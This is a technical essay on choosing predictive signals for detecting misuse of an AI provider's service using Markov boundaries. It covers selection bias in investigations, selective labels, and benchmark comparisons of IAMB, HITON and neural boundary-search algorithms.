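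Dai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias*, discuss a small version of this graph, in which one hidden cause drives four measured variables. No conditional independence holds among the four, so a search that relies on conditional independence cannot distinguish this graph from one in which all four variables are directly connected. For linear relationships with normal errors, the hidden cause does leave a trace. If it has variance 1 and affects variable i with strength λᵢ, the covariance of variables i and j is λᵢλⱼ. Therefore

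cov(X₁, X₃) · cov(X₂, X₄) = cov(X₁, X₄) · cov(X₂, X₃),

because both sides equal λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄. This equality can reveal that a single cause lies behind the four variables, but it doesn't make any of them redundant.

The boundary shrinks again if some signals respond to intent only through others. If intent affects technique count (N) only through live-system activity (O), and the provider records O, then N still adds no information about intent once O is known. Similarly, a score that the provider computes entirely from stored text adds no information beyond that text. The result that every signal belongs in the boundary applies when each signal responds directly to intent.

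Membership in the boundary says nothing about how much a signal contributes, and a short list can come close to the full one. Suppose one account in 10,000 has harmful intent. Each signal fires for 60 percent of those accounts and for 5 percent of the others, independently of the other signals once we know the intent. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of intent by 0.6/0.05 = 12 for each signal that fires. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, so if the provider records only signals that fire, the probability of intent is:

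- 0.12 percent with one signal;
- 1.4 percent with two;
- 15 percent with three;
- 67 percent with four.

These figures are for accounts on which every recorded signal fires, which is uncommon even among accounts with harmful intent. Each signal that does not fire multiplies the odds of harmful intent by 0.4/0.95, or 0.42. If only three of four signals fire, the probability falls to 7 percent. The next table shows results for a million accounts, 100 of them with harmful intent, when the provider flags any account whose probability exceeds 50 percent.

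| Signals recorded | Firing signals needed for a flag | Flagged accounts with intent (of 100) | Flagged accounts without intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 13 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 63 | 3 |
| 20 | 8 | 98 | 3 |

If 200 such signals exist, the exact boundary includes all of them. But a provider that records any 20 of them flags 98 of the 100 accounts, so the other 180 signals can add at most two more accounts. Predictions of misuse are less certain than predictions of intent, since not everyone who intends harm carries it out. If half of those who intend harm carry it out, and nobody else causes serious misuse, the probability of misuse is half the probability of intent.

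These probabilities depend heavily on the signals being independent. If four signals always fire together because they respond to the same sentence in a prompt, they provide no more evidence than one signal, and the probability is 0.12 percent instead of 67 percent. A less extreme kind of dependence comes from innocent people who behave like attackers. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a security professional whose work sets off each signal as often as an attacker's does. Four firing signals then give a probability of only 9 percent. More signals of this kind can't raise it much further, because they can't distinguish the professionals from the attackers, and the professionals outnumber the attackers ten to one. The provider would need a different kind of evidence, such as proof that the customer has permission to test the system. OpenAI responded to this ambiguity with a trust-based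 pilot programme that aims to give defenders its most capable models first.

### What investigation does to the data

So far, the outcome Y has been unknown only when the provider makes a prediction. To learn which signals predict misuse, the provider also needs past accounts for which it knows Y. These usually come from investigations, and investigators don't choose accounts at random.

In the version of the five-signal example where the provider records O, suppose 20,000 accounts have live-system activity and half of those have irregular payment. O screens off P, so one account in five contributes to misuse in each half. Investigators open a case more often if the payment is irregular, and also if the account has done harm, perhaps because the police telephone and nobody logs the call.

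| Accounts with O = 1 | Irregular payment | Normal payment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of investigation if Y = 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Chance of investigation if Y = 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Investigated, of 2,000 misusing accounts | 1,400 | 800 |
| Investigated, of 8,000 other accounts | 4,000 | 400 |
| Share misusing among investigated accounts | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Share misusing among all accounts | 0.20 | 0.20 |

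In the case files, irregular payment looks like strong evidence of innocence, because an investigated account with normal payment must have attracted attention for some other reason, often misuse. Investigation is a collider caused by both P and Y, and a dataset of investigated accounts conditions on it.

The definition by Li and colleagues gives the same result. P, O and Y all influence who gets investigated, so plain lines join the three in the graph for the case files, and the boundary of Y grows from {O, V, W} to {P, O, V, W}. This boundary is correct for investigated accounts, but the provider would be wrong to apply it to everybody else.

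The false association can also make irregular payment seem a sign of misuse rather than innocence, as it would if investigators followed up a police call only when the payment also looked odd. The association vanishes only if the chance of investigation is exactly the product of a factor that depends only on payment and a factor that depends only on misuse, and faithfulness rules out that coincidence.

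This problem also occurs in other fields. Li and colleagues describe cells that researchers grow for several generations before measuring their genes. Fast-growing cells take over the culture, so two genes that both affect growth can appear related even when neither influences the other. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) discusses police records, which contain only people whom officers decided to stop. If minority status affects that decision, a study of racial bias that relies on these records uses a distorted sample.

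Selective recording can even look like hidden intent. Dai and colleagues took four unrelated variables and kept only the cases in which their weighted sum fell within a certain range. Among those cases, the variables were related, and their covariances had the same pattern that a single hidden cause produces. A provider that found this pattern in its case files could not conclude from it alone that a common intent produced the signals.

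Collecting more case files does not correct the bias from investigating some accounts more often than others. *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) proves that, without further assumptions or outside data, the true P(y | x) can be recovered from selected cases if and only if selection is independent of Y given x. Otherwise, different rates of misuse can produce the same files. Suppose half of the accounts in a group misuse the model, and investigators examine 80 percent of these but only 20 percent of the others. Then 80 percent of the files show misuse. However many files the provider collected, it could not distinguish this group from a randomly sampled one in which 80 percent of accounts misuse the model.

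The provider also can't safely fill in the missing outcomes. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In the version described in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), the data include the true outcome only if a decision-maker makes a particular choice, and that choice can depend on unrecorded information. Child protection services face the same problem because, as *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) explains, the result of an investigation exists only if a call worker decided that the call warranted one.

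In the table, 1,800 of the 4,000 misusing accounts are never investigated. If the provider records every uninvestigated account as innocent, the recorded misuse rate is 14 percent among accounts with irregular payment and 8 percent among those with normal payment. Irregular payment is not evidence of either guilt or innocence, but it looks like evidence of guilt in these records and like evidence of innocence in the case files alone.

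If the provider makes no assumption about the missing outcomes, it can only calculate limits on the share of accounts that misuse the model. The lower limit is the share if all uninvestigated accounts are innocent, and the upper limit is the share if all of them misuse the model. The true share is between 14 and 60 percent for accounts with irregular payment, and between 8 and 96 percent for accounts with normal payment. These ranges overlap, so the data don't show which group is riskier.

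### When a ban prevents the harm

If an investigation ends in a ban before any harm occurs, the provider never learns whether the account would have contributed to serious misuse. Doctors have the same difficulty with patients who receive treatment. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four risks that a medical prediction might describe, and these distinctions also apply to bans.

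Suppose 200 of 1,000 similar accounts would end in serious misuse if the provider did nothing. The provider bans 150 of these, along with 100 harmless accounts. In 30 of the 150 cases, the operator already has what it needs and still does the harm after the ban.

| What the prediction describes | Accounts | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, whether or not a ban comes first | 80 | 8% |
| Misuse or a ban | 300 | 30% |
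| Misuse before any ban | 50 | 5% |
| Misuse if the provider never intervened | 200 | 20% |

A provider deciding whether to ban an account needs the 20 percent. The other three probabilities depend on the banning policy behind the data, so they become wrong when the policy changes. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a similar problem with QRISK3, which estimates the risk of heart attack and stroke. Some people in its data started taking statins, which lower that risk, after the study began, so its estimates are lower than the risk without treatment. A doctor who overlooked this could treat too few patients. Similarly, a provider that learned only from harm that actually happened would underestimate the risk from the accounts it is best at stopping, and its predictions would fail if it then banned fewer of them.

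Estimating the 20 percent requires strong assumptions. The provider must have recorded everything that both influenced its bans and predicts harm, which is doubtful if reviewers act on hunches or confidential tips. It must also have left some accounts of every kind unbanned. If it always bans accounts with a certain combination of signals, it has no unbanned ones to learn from. A dataset of only banned accounts, such as one provider's set of 832, can't meet this second requirement.

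Often the only recorded outcome is the ban, and its Markov boundary can differ from that of misuse. If reviewers consider payment when deciding whether to ban, P is a direct cause of the ban and belongs in its boundary, even though O screens off P from misuse.

Using such a signal can make predictions of misuse worse. Suppose reviewers ban half of the live-system accounts with irregular payment and a tenth of those with normal payment, although the true rate of misuse is 0.2 in both groups. A predictor that learns from bans and uses payment gives the two groups probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. If the groups are equally large, a predictor that learns from bans but ignores payment gives every account 0.3. The average squared error in predicting misuse is 0.21 with payment and 0.17 without it. The predictor that uses payment is still better at predicting bans, and the provider can check predictions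 only against bans.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove a general version. They consider a signal that has a linear effect on predictions of the recorded outcome. Dropping it improves predictions of the true outcome if, given the other signals, it is unrelated to the true outcome or related to it in the opposite direction. They also tested the idea on health data by training two models to predict patients' future medical spending, then using them to look for patients who would have at least three chronic diseases. One model used 150 predictors, including past spending and demographic details, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more of these patients, regardless of how many people a care programme could take.

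This limits the earlier advice to keep a doubtful signal when only accuracy matters. That advice is sound if the recorded outcome is correct or its errors are random noise. When the errors come from reviewers' habits, a provider has to ask whether each signal predicts misuse or only what reviewers record.

Testing on fresh data will not answer that question if the fresh outcomes are also bans. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) recommend treating measurement of the outcome as a separate step from prediction, with its own checks. Their oracle test is a thought experiment in which one imagines a model that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly and considers what worries would remain. A model that perfectly predicted a provider's bans would save its reviewers time but would repeat all their mistakes.

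### What better data could fix

The easiest improvement is to log why investigators opened each case. If they act only on payment, live-system activity and outside reports, and the provider records all three, then whether a case is investigated is independent of misuse given these signals. The theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues then implies that the case files give correct probabilities for any predictor that uses all three signals. The unlogged police call in the example breaks this condition. Logging it as an outside report would restore the condition, provided that no other unrecorded clue to misuse led to investigations.

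A provider can sometimes correct for a reason that it doesn't want in the predictor. Let x be the signals in the predictor and c the other recorded reasons for investigation. If x and c together screen off investigation from misuse, Bareinboim and colleagues show that

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, c, investigated) · P(c | x),

where the sum runs over the values of c. The case files supply the first factor. The second has to come from the whole population, and here a provider is better off than most researchers, because its logs cover all accounts and only the outcomes are missing.

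If investigators choose accounts based on unrecorded hunches, the provider can choose some accounts at random instead. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions that allow exact estimates. The missing outcomes must be missing at random given the recorded signals, and every kind of account must have a real chance of yielding an outcome. Random audits satisfy both by design. In the payment example, auditing 500 random accounts from each payment group would find about 100 cases of misuse in each, so the false association would disappear.

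Audits work there because misuse is common among live-system accounts. If the base rate across all accounts is one in 100,000, an audit of 10,000 random accounts would probably find no misuse. Finding none would show with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about three in 10,000, which is 30 times the assumed base rate. The provider would have to read the conversations of thousands of innocent people to get that weak result. It can concentrate audits where misuse is more likely, as long as it records each account's chance of selection and corrects for it. But it will still learn little about kinds of misuse that none of its signals suggest.

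When the recorded outcomes are biased judgements, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group, even one too small to train a model, and using it to check which signals help. A provider could do this with accounts whose activity a victim or a court later confirmed. These accounts are also a selected sample, but different people selected them for different reasons. Guerdan and colleagues similarly recommend testing whether a model trained on one imperfect outcome can predict several others. A signal that predicts bans but not victims' reports or later convictions is suspect, although much misuse leads to neither a report nor a conviction.

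A provider cannot observe what a banned account would have done. It might leave some accounts suspected of minor spam active and watch them, but it could not responsibly do this with a suspected weapons effort. For the gravest outcomes, it has to rely on judgement about harm that never happened. But it can test which signals stay useful under different assumptions about that harm, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did by simulating crimes missing from arrest records. In their simulations, whether adding the neighbourhood of an arrest improved predictions depended on the assumed relation between neighbourhood and crime, which could not be determined from the arrest data.

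## Benchmarks: how well algorithms find the boundary in data

Even if a provider knows the outcome Y correctly for a large sample of accounts, it has to find the boundary without a causal graph. It can't try every set of signals, because 200 signals form about 10⁶⁰ sets. Researchers have therefore built algorithms that assemble the boundary one signal at a time, testing whether each signal adds information about Y beyond certain other signals.

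### Growing and shrinking: IAMB

*Algorithms for Large Scale Markov Blanket Discovery* (Tsamardinos and Aliferis, 2003) introduced IAMB (Incremental Association Markov Blanket), one of the simplest algorithms for finding the boundary. In the growing phase, IAMB starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the signal that provides the most information about Y beyond what the set already provides. When no remaining signal adds information, the shrinking phase removes any member that adds no information about Y beyond what the other members provide.

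Running IAMB on the five-signal example requires a whole population, and the earlier figures are consistent with a population of 11 million accounts. One million of them have irregular payment. Of those, 10,000 work on live systems, as do 10,000 of the other ten million. One in five of these 20,000 live-system accounts contributes to serious misuse, 4,000 in all, and no other accounts do. Outsiders watch half of all accounts, and innocent accounts attract false reports at the same rates whether or not they work on live systems. The table shows how much of the total uncertainty about Y each signal would remove at each step.

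| Signal | At the start | Given O | Given O and V |
|---|---|---|---|
| O, live-system activity | 72% | in the set | in the set |
| N, technique count | 18% | 0 | 0 |
| P, payment irregularity | 6% | 0 | 0 |
| V, outside report | 5% | 3% | in the set |
| W, outside watching | 0 | 0 | 0.3% |

IAMB adds O first. It adds V next, because O screens off N and P, which had looked more useful than V. Conditioning on V makes W informative, because V is a collider, so IAMB adds W too. The shrinking phase removes nothing, leaving the correct boundary, {O, V, W}.

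The shrinking phase is meant to correct early mistakes. In a small sample, N might look more informative than O by chance and enter first. O would enter next, and the shrinking phase would then remove N.

Tsamardinos and Aliferis prove that IAMB finds the boundary if the data are faithful to a causal graph and the tests are reliable. Faithfulness matters because IAMB adds a signal only if it improves prediction beyond the signals already in the set. If misuse occurred exactly when one of two signals fired but not both, neither signal might predict anything alone, and IAMB would add neither. IAMB finds W only because it adds V first.

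### Smaller tests: HITON-MB

IAMB tests each candidate against the whole set it has built. If that set contains ten yes-or-no signals, they divide the accounts into 1,024 groups, and the test needs enough accounts in each. Aliferis, Statnikov and colleagues (2010), in *Local Causal and Markov Blanket Induction for Causal Discovery and Feature Selection*, describe HITON-MB, which holds only a few signals fixed at a time. On the five-signal example, it works like this:

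1. Rank the signals by their individual association with Y and discard any that have none. The order is O, N, P, V, and W drops out for now.
2. Go down the ranking and keep each signal unless some small group of the signals kept so far screens it off from Y. O stays, O screens off N and P, and V stays. This leaves the direct cause and the direct effect.
3. Search in the same way around each signal found. The neighbours of O are P, N and Y, and those of V are Y and W. P, N and W are therefore possible co-parents.
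4. Test each possible co-parent again, this time also holding fixed the neighbour it shares with Y. W becomes informative given V, so it joins the boundary. P and N still add nothing given O.

The analyst limits how many signals a test may hold fixed. With a limit of three, yes-or-no signals split the data into at most eight groups. The limit reduces the data and computing time needed, but it can leave unnecessary signals in the result. For example, if it takes four signals to screen off a fifth, HITON-MB never runs the test that would remove the fifth.

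The proof that HITON-MB is correct assumes faithfulness, correct test results, and no hidden variable that affects two or more of the recorded variables. A user's intent violates the last assumption because it is hidden and affects more than one recorded signal.

### One test per signal: total conditioning

The simplest search tests each signal once, with all the others held fixed, and keeps those that still add information. *Neural Autoregressive Flows for Markov Boundary Learning* (Nguyen, Duong and colleagues, 2026) calls this total conditioning and credits it to a 2008 paper by Jean-Philippe Pellet and André Elisseeff. In the five-signal example, the test for W would compare accounts with the same values of P, O, N and V, so the accounts would be split into 16 groups. With 200 yes-or-no signals, there would be 2¹⁹⁹ groups, far more than any provider has accounts.

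Total conditioning is much easier if all relationships are linear. A single regression on all the signals then tests every one of them, and the cases only need to comfortably outnumber the signals. Nguyen and colleagues tested total conditioning on simulated linear data using the F1 score, which combines the share of selected variables that belong to the boundary with the share of the boundary that the method found. A perfect score is 100. Total conditioning scored 99 with 30 variables and 1,000 cases, 87 with 1,000 variables and 5,000 cases, and 53 with 5,000 variables and 5,000 cases.

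Total conditioning also keeps only strongly relevant signals, so it discards both of two interchangeable ones.

### Results on simulated networks and real data

When researchers simulate data from a known graph, they know the true boundary, so they can count an algorithm's mistakes. Tsamardinos and Aliferis did this with random networks of up to 1,000 variables and samples of 1,000 to 20,000 cases. They scored each method on how well it separated members of the boundary from other variables, where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. When one of the six members was a co-parent, ranking the variables by individual association scored 96 and IAMB scored 92. When four of the seven members were co-parents, ranking scored 74 and IAMB scored 87. The advantage of a boundary search over ranking therefore depends on how many signals behave like W. For samples under 300 cases, Tsamardinos and Aliferis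 still recommended simpler methods such as ranking, because IAMB needs more data.

Aliferis and colleagues ran a much broader test on 13 real datasets from fields such as medicine, drug discovery, text classification and finance. The datasets had 86 to 139,351 variables and 216 to 15,779 cases. They compared 43 alternatives, including no selection, with a reference method called HITON-PC, which stops after the second step above and so looks for direct causes and effects but not co-parents. To measure accuracy, they trained a standard classifier on each selected set and calculated its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

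| Compared with 43 alternatives | HITON-PC better | No significant difference | HITON-PC worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewness of variables kept | 21 | 16 | 6 |
| Predictive accuracy | 9 | 33 | 1 |

On average, HITON-PC and HITON-MB kept only a few percent of the variables. The six alternatives that kept fewer had AUCs 0.06 to 0.10 lower. The one alternative that predicted better, a method that ranks variables individually, had an AUC only 0.018 higher on average and kept far more variables. Using every variable did not predict significantly better than HITON-PC.

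This is good evidence that a provider could discard most of its signals and lose little accuracy, at least when the outcome is common enough to study. But "no significant difference" across at most 13 datasets doesn't mean that two methods are equally accurate. The dataset closest to a provider's problem covered personal bankruptcy, with 147 variables and 7,063 people. If an outcome affects one in 100,000, even the largest dataset would be expected to contain less than one case.

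In a companion paper with the same title, Aliferis, Statnikov and colleagues (2010) tested how much co-parents matter for prediction. They used data from nine known networks to train classifiers on the true direct causes and effects, with and without the true co-parents. Adding the co-parents never raised average accuracy by more than 0.02. A provider might reasonably hope for a larger gain, since W provides about a tenth of the available information about live-system accounts in the five-signal example.

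They also counted how many true members HITON-PC missed. One experiment used an 800-variable network they had learned from real lung cancer data. In that network, the diagnosis had 26 direct causes and effects. The table gives the average number missed for each limit on how many variables a statistical test could hold fixed. For the last column, they flipped a tenth of the outcomes at random and added thousands of irrelevant variables.

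| Cases | Missed of 26, limit of one | Missed of 26, limit of three | Limit of three, flipped outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.3 | 18.2 | 23.4 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 15.1 | 21.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 17.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

A higher limit meant more misses in small samples, because the algorithm then tests each variable more times. Many of these tests are weak, and a single wrong result is enough to remove a variable. Adding irrelevant variables without flipping any outcomes raised the misses slightly with 100 cases, from 18.2 to 18.4 at a limit of three, and left them unchanged in larger samples.

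With 100 cases and no flipped outcomes, HITON-PC missed 18 of the 26 variables. The classifier still reached an AUC of 0.99 because the variables HITON-PC found carried much the same information as those it missed. Accurate predictions therefore don't show that an algorithm has found the boundary. This may not matter to a provider that only wants predictions from today's data, but it does matter if the provider plans to stop logging everything the algorithm left out.

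### A neural search

Most of these tests assume that variables take a few discrete values or are linearly related. Nguyen and colleagues replace them with a neural network that estimates how uncertain Y remains given any set of signals. They train the network once, hiding randomly chosen variables so that it can handle any combination later. Their search, FANSITEMB, grows and shrinks a set of signals much as IAMB does. Each growing step adds the signal that leaves the least uncertainty about Y. The search can continue through a few steps that bring almost no gain, so it can add signals that help only in combination.

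This goal fits the provider's problem well because the set that leaves the least uncertainty also loses the least information. The guarantees still depend on faithfulness, no hidden common causes, and a network that can estimate the uncertainty accurately.

Nguyen and colleagues compared FANSITEMB with six other methods. The table gives average F1 scores for three of the seven methods, with each variable taken in turn as the outcome.

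| Data | Variables | Cases | IAMB | Total conditioning | FANSITEMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear, few connections | 30 | 1,000 | 48 | 99 | 99 |
| Simulated, linear, many connections | 100 | 5,000 | 41 | 78 | 97 |
| Simulated, nonlinear | 30 | 1,000 | 30 | 56 | 91 |
| Measured proteins in human cells | 11 | 853 | 21 | 64 | 84 |
| Simulated gene activity | 100 | 9,000 | 34 | 14 | 84 |

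FANSITEMB is clearly ahead on nonlinear data and on the biological networks. Its scores on linear data don't measure the neural network's performance, because Nguyen and colleagues replaced the network with an exact formula for the uncertainty in those tests. IAMB's score of 48 on an easy linear problem is surprisingly low, so the way they configured it may explain part of the gap.

The method is built for continuous variables, but Y and many usage signals are yes-or-no. The scores also average over all the variables in a network, so they don't show how well the search would perform on one very rare outcome. For such an outcome, a network could estimate the overall uncertainty almost perfectly and still learn nothing about the rare cases.

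### Event logs

Business event logs, which list what happened in each case and in what order, resemble a provider's records much more closely than gene data do. Hinkka, Lehto and colleagues (2017), in *Structural Feature Selection for Event Logs*, compared ways of choosing predictors from such logs. They turned each sequence of events into signals, such as how often an activity occurred, how often one activity directly followed another, and which of two activities came first. A provider could compute similar signals from an agent's tool calls.

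Their first test used 4,000 cases and up to 1,864 signals. They predicted whether a case would last more than a week (36 percent did) and whether it was a request for information (15 percent were). One method learned a causal graph of all the signals and took the outcome's Markov blanket from it. It was very slow and often did not finish. On the least favourable types of signal, it took over ten thousand times as long as on the most favourable. They therefore left it out of the next test, which used 40,000 cases.

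This result is evidence against learning the whole graph on a desktop computer, but not against searching for the boundary directly. Aliferis and colleagues ran HITON-PC's local search on their dataset with 139,351 variables in 10 to 52 minutes per setting. Hinkka and colleagues didn't test IAMB or HITON-MB, so their study doesn't show how a local search would perform on event logs.

A simpler method clustered signals that behaved alike across cases and kept one from each cluster, without using the outcome. Across the logs, it was about as accurate as any method that remained in the comparison. One exception was a hospital log with 84,503 signals and only 1,143 cases, where combining clustering with a method that uses the outcome worked better.

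When misuse is rare, clustering signals without using the outcome has an advantage. A provider could form the groups from millions of accounts whose outcomes it doesn't know, then reserve its few confirmed cases for choosing among the groups. But clustering doesn't show whether a group is related to misuse, and two signals that nearly always agree might differ on the few accounts involved in misuse.

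### A hundred cases of misuse

The outcomes in these studies were far more common than serious misuse. If one in 100,000 accounts contributes to serious misuse, a provider with ten million accounts would have only 100 cases, even if it found every one.

To test whether a signal adds anything to five yes-or-no signals, the provider has to compare accounts within 2⁵ = 32 groups. If the misuse cases are spread evenly, there are about three in each group. With seven signals, there are 128 groups and an average of fewer than one case in each. In practice, the cases would bunch together, which would help in a few groups but leave many others with no cases.

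Data on millions of innocent accounts doesn't make up for having only 100 misusing ones. It gives a very precise estimate of how often a signal fires for innocent users, but the comparison between the two groups can be no more precise than the estimate for the 100 misusing accounts. For reasonably common signals, comparing those 100 with 10,000 randomly chosen innocent accounts would work almost as well as using all ten million, and would involve examining far fewer people.

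If a signal fires in none of the three misuse cases in a group, its true rate among misusing accounts of that kind could still be as high as 63 percent, by the usual 95 percent limit. The test would show no significant association, and an algorithm that treats this as independence would drop the signal. Aliferis and colleagues note that a test may fail to find a dependence because there is none, because the sample is too small, or because the test is wrong for that kind of relationship.

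Their software skips any test with too few cases per cell of its table to avoid this mistake. This safeguard fails when the outcome is rare. A test of one yes-or-no signal given five others has 128 cells, counting both values of the signal and of Y. Ten million accounts give an average of 78,000 per cell, so the test appears to have ample data even though each group has only three misuse cases.

Default thresholds can fail too. One version of IAMB in the 2010 comparison used an information threshold of 0.01. In the population of 11 million accounts described above, the total uncertainty about Y is 0.0047 bits per account, so no signal, not even O, could reach that threshold.

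W would be hard to detect even if a provider recorded O and V perfectly and knew the outcome for every live-system account in its sample. By the standard approximation, a test at the 5 percent level would need about 830 of these accounts, about 170 of them misusing, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting W. With 100 misusing accounts, the chance would be only slightly above 50 percent.

Mislabelled accounts make the problem worse. If reviewers wrongly record one innocent account in 1,000 as misuse, ten million accounts yield about 10,000 false cases alongside the 100 real ones, so the algorithm would find a boundary for reviewers' mistakes rather than misuse.

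### What a provider can do about it

Some of the shortage comes from the choice of test. Suppose a signal fires for 20 percent of misusing accounts and 10 percent of innocent ones in each of the 32 groups. With 100 cases, a test that allows the signal to behave differently in every group has, in theory, a 28 percent chance of detecting this difference. A test that assumes the same shift in every group can combine the groups, which raises the chance to about 80 percent. The assumption can be wrong, since a signal might point to misuse in one group and to innocence in another. The assumption would do no harm for W, because watching lowers the probability of misuse whether or not there is a report.

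False-discovery control addresses the opposite mistake, selecting useless signals. A provider that tests 500 useless signals at the 5 percent level should expect about 25 to look useful. The Bonferroni correction, the classic remedy, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, which makes real signals harder to detect. False-discovery control is less strict and limits the expected share of useless signals among those selected.

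Aliferis and colleagues tried it as a filter before HITON-PC, keeping only variables whose individual association with the outcome passed. They measured how far the selected variables were from the outcome in the true graph, on a scale where 0 means that all were direct causes or effects and 1 is no better than random. The filter improved the average score from 0.20 to 0.04 with 5,000 cases and from 0.48 to 0.19 with 200. But a method that selected one correct variable and missed all the others would also score 0. The filter can't recover a missed signal, and applying it to all of a provider's signals before searching would usually delete W.

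More cases reduce misses. If ten similar providers pooled their records, they would have 1,000 cases, or about eight in each of the 128 groups that seven yes-or-no signals form. But each additional signal doubles the number of groups, so ten times as many cases allow only about three more signals with the same number of cases per group. Pooling also assumes that the signals mean the same thing at every provider. A provider could instead get more cases by counting milder misuse, but then it would find the boundary of a different outcome.

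Expert knowledge can fill some of the gaps in the data. If investigators can draw a credible causal graph, the provider can read the boundary from it without running any tests, as in the five-signal example. The provider can also combine expert knowledge with tests. Aliferis and colleagues note that an analyst can lock a variable into or out of the candidate set when other evidence settles whether it belongs, so that a chance test result can't reverse that decision. For example, investigators who know that outside watching affects reports could lock W in.

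An expert's graph can be wrong, and 100 cases are enough to check some of its claims but not all of them. In the five-signal example, the provider can check the claim that O screens off P by comparing payment records among live-system accounts, a group that includes all 100 misuse cases. The provider would probably notice if irregular payment were twice as common among the misusing accounts as among the innocent ones, but could easily miss a slight difference, so it would be safer to keep logging P unless the cost or intrusion was substantial.

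## Tests under changed conditions: whether the chosen signals keep working

In practice, the relationships between signals and misuse change over time, though the five-signal example has so far held them fixed. The effect depends on which relationship changes. If a bank starts issuing cards in a new way, many innocent payments may look irregular (P), but this doesn't affect the predictions of a provider that knows live-system activity (O), because it already ignores payment. If the provider makes it easier for outsiders to report accounts, a report (V) is no longer the same evidence of misuse. If the provider releases a more capable model, more live-system work may end in real harm, which would make even the 0.2 probability of misuse for accounts with O = 1 out of date.

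Piccininni and colleagues explain that causes tend to be safer predictors than effects because the process by which a cause produces its effect usually doesn't depend on how common the cause is. In their Alzheimer's example, a model based on the gene variant is still the best candidate where the variant is rarer. A model based on tau protein, an effect of the disease, will probably give wrong probabilities where tau levels differ, even if the disease raises tau in the same way everywhere. Outside reports resemble tau because they are an effect of what is being predicted, misuse. If misuse became half as common among live-system accounts, a report on a watched account would imply a 0.53 probability of misuse instead of 0.71, even though reporters behaved as before.

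### The stable blanket

The survey *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) presents finding the Markov boundary, which it calls causal feature selection, as a way to cope with new conditions and manipulated inputs. But the boundary includes direct effects such as V, which are fragile.

Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, define a set that leaves out the fragile part. They assume data from several environments, which for a provider might be months, countries or versions of the model. A set of signals generalizes if the expected outcome, given those signals, is the same in every environment. When the causal graph is known, the best such set is the stable blanket:

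1. Find the direct effects of Y that the changes act on directly.
2. Remove them and everything downstream of them.
3. Among the remaining signals, take the smallest set that screens off the others from Y.

Pfister and colleagues prove that the stable blanket contains the direct causes of Y, any direct effects that remain after step 2, and the co-parents of those effects. No other set that generalizes has a lower mean squared error. If nothing changes, the stable blanket is the whole Markov boundary. If the changes act on every variable except Y, it contains only the direct causes.

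In the five-signal example, suppose the provider introduces a one-click reporting form. The form directly affects V, so step 2 removes V. Outside watching (W) is uninformative without V, so it drops out too, leaving {O}.

To measure the resulting loss, suppose the form raises the chance of a report on a misusing account from 0.5 to 0.6 if somebody is watching and from 0.05 to 0.1 if nobody is. For an innocent account, the chance rises from 0.05 to 0.2 if somebody is watching and from 0.001 to 0.05 if nobody is. Outsiders still watch half of the 20,000 live-system accounts.

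| Predictor | Log loss before the form, bits per account | Log loss after the form |
|---|---|---|
| O alone | 0.7219 | 0.7219 |
| O, V and W, with the old probabilities | 0.6345 | 0.7623 |
| O, V and W, relearned after the form | – | 0.6778 |

Dropping V and W before the form arrives would lose the 0.0874 bits per account that they add to O. Once the form is in use, keeping them with their old probabilities is worse than dropping them. Before the form, a provider that suspends accounts above a 0.8 probability of misuse would have suspended 108 reported accounts that nobody watched, 8 of them innocent. With the form, the same rule suspends 600 such accounts, 400 of them innocent.

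The last row shows that V and W become useful again once the provider has learned what they now indicate. The stable blanket is therefore most useful after a change, until enough outcomes have been confirmed to relearn the probabilities. For predictions made before any report can exist, using the stable blanket loses no predictive information, because the boundary was already {O}.

Whether using only stable signals improves prediction also depends on the size of the change. Pfister and colleagues give an example with a numerical outcome, Y = X₁ + ε, and a direct effect of Y, X₂ = Y + I + ε′. All the noise terms have variance 1, and I is a shift that differs between environments. If the training data contain no shift, the best estimate of Y is the average of X₁ and X₂, with an expected squared error of 0.5. The stable blanket is X₁ alone, with an error of 1. In a new environment that shifts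 X₂ by c, the average has an error of 0.5 + c²/4, while the error from X₁ is still 1. The stable blanket is therefore better only if c exceeds √2, or about 1.4 standard deviations of the noise. The average has an error of 0.75 at c = 1 and 4.5 at c = 4.

The danger is smaller when the training data already contain varied shifts. In this example, a regression on the pooled data gives X₂ a weight of 1/(2 + Var(I)), which falls from 0.5 with no shifts to 0.1 when the shifts have a variance of 8.

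All this assumes that the changes leave the causal graph's arrows in place and do not act directly on Y. The more capable model in the opening example breaks the second assumption, and then no choice among the five signals helps until the provider has new outcomes. To find the stable blanket from data rather than from a known graph, a provider also needs faithfulness and past environments varied enough to expose every unstable signal. If 100 confirmed cases were spread over five model versions, each version would have about 20, too few to tell a stable relationship from a moderately unstable one. But unlike most researchers, the provider knows about its own policy changes in advance and can use that knowledge to carry out the first step.

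### Hidden variables and loops

When some variables are hidden, Xiang's main results require that the changes act on neither Y nor any signal in Y's district, which contains the signals connected to Y through hidden common causes. If the provider can't record O, technique count (N) is in that district. The reporting form does not act on N, so the results apply, and the stable blanket is {P, N}. A new way of counting techniques does act on N, so the results don't cover it. Xiang shows that a stable set can sometimes still exist in such cases, and in this small graph, dropping N and keeping {P, V, W} gives one.

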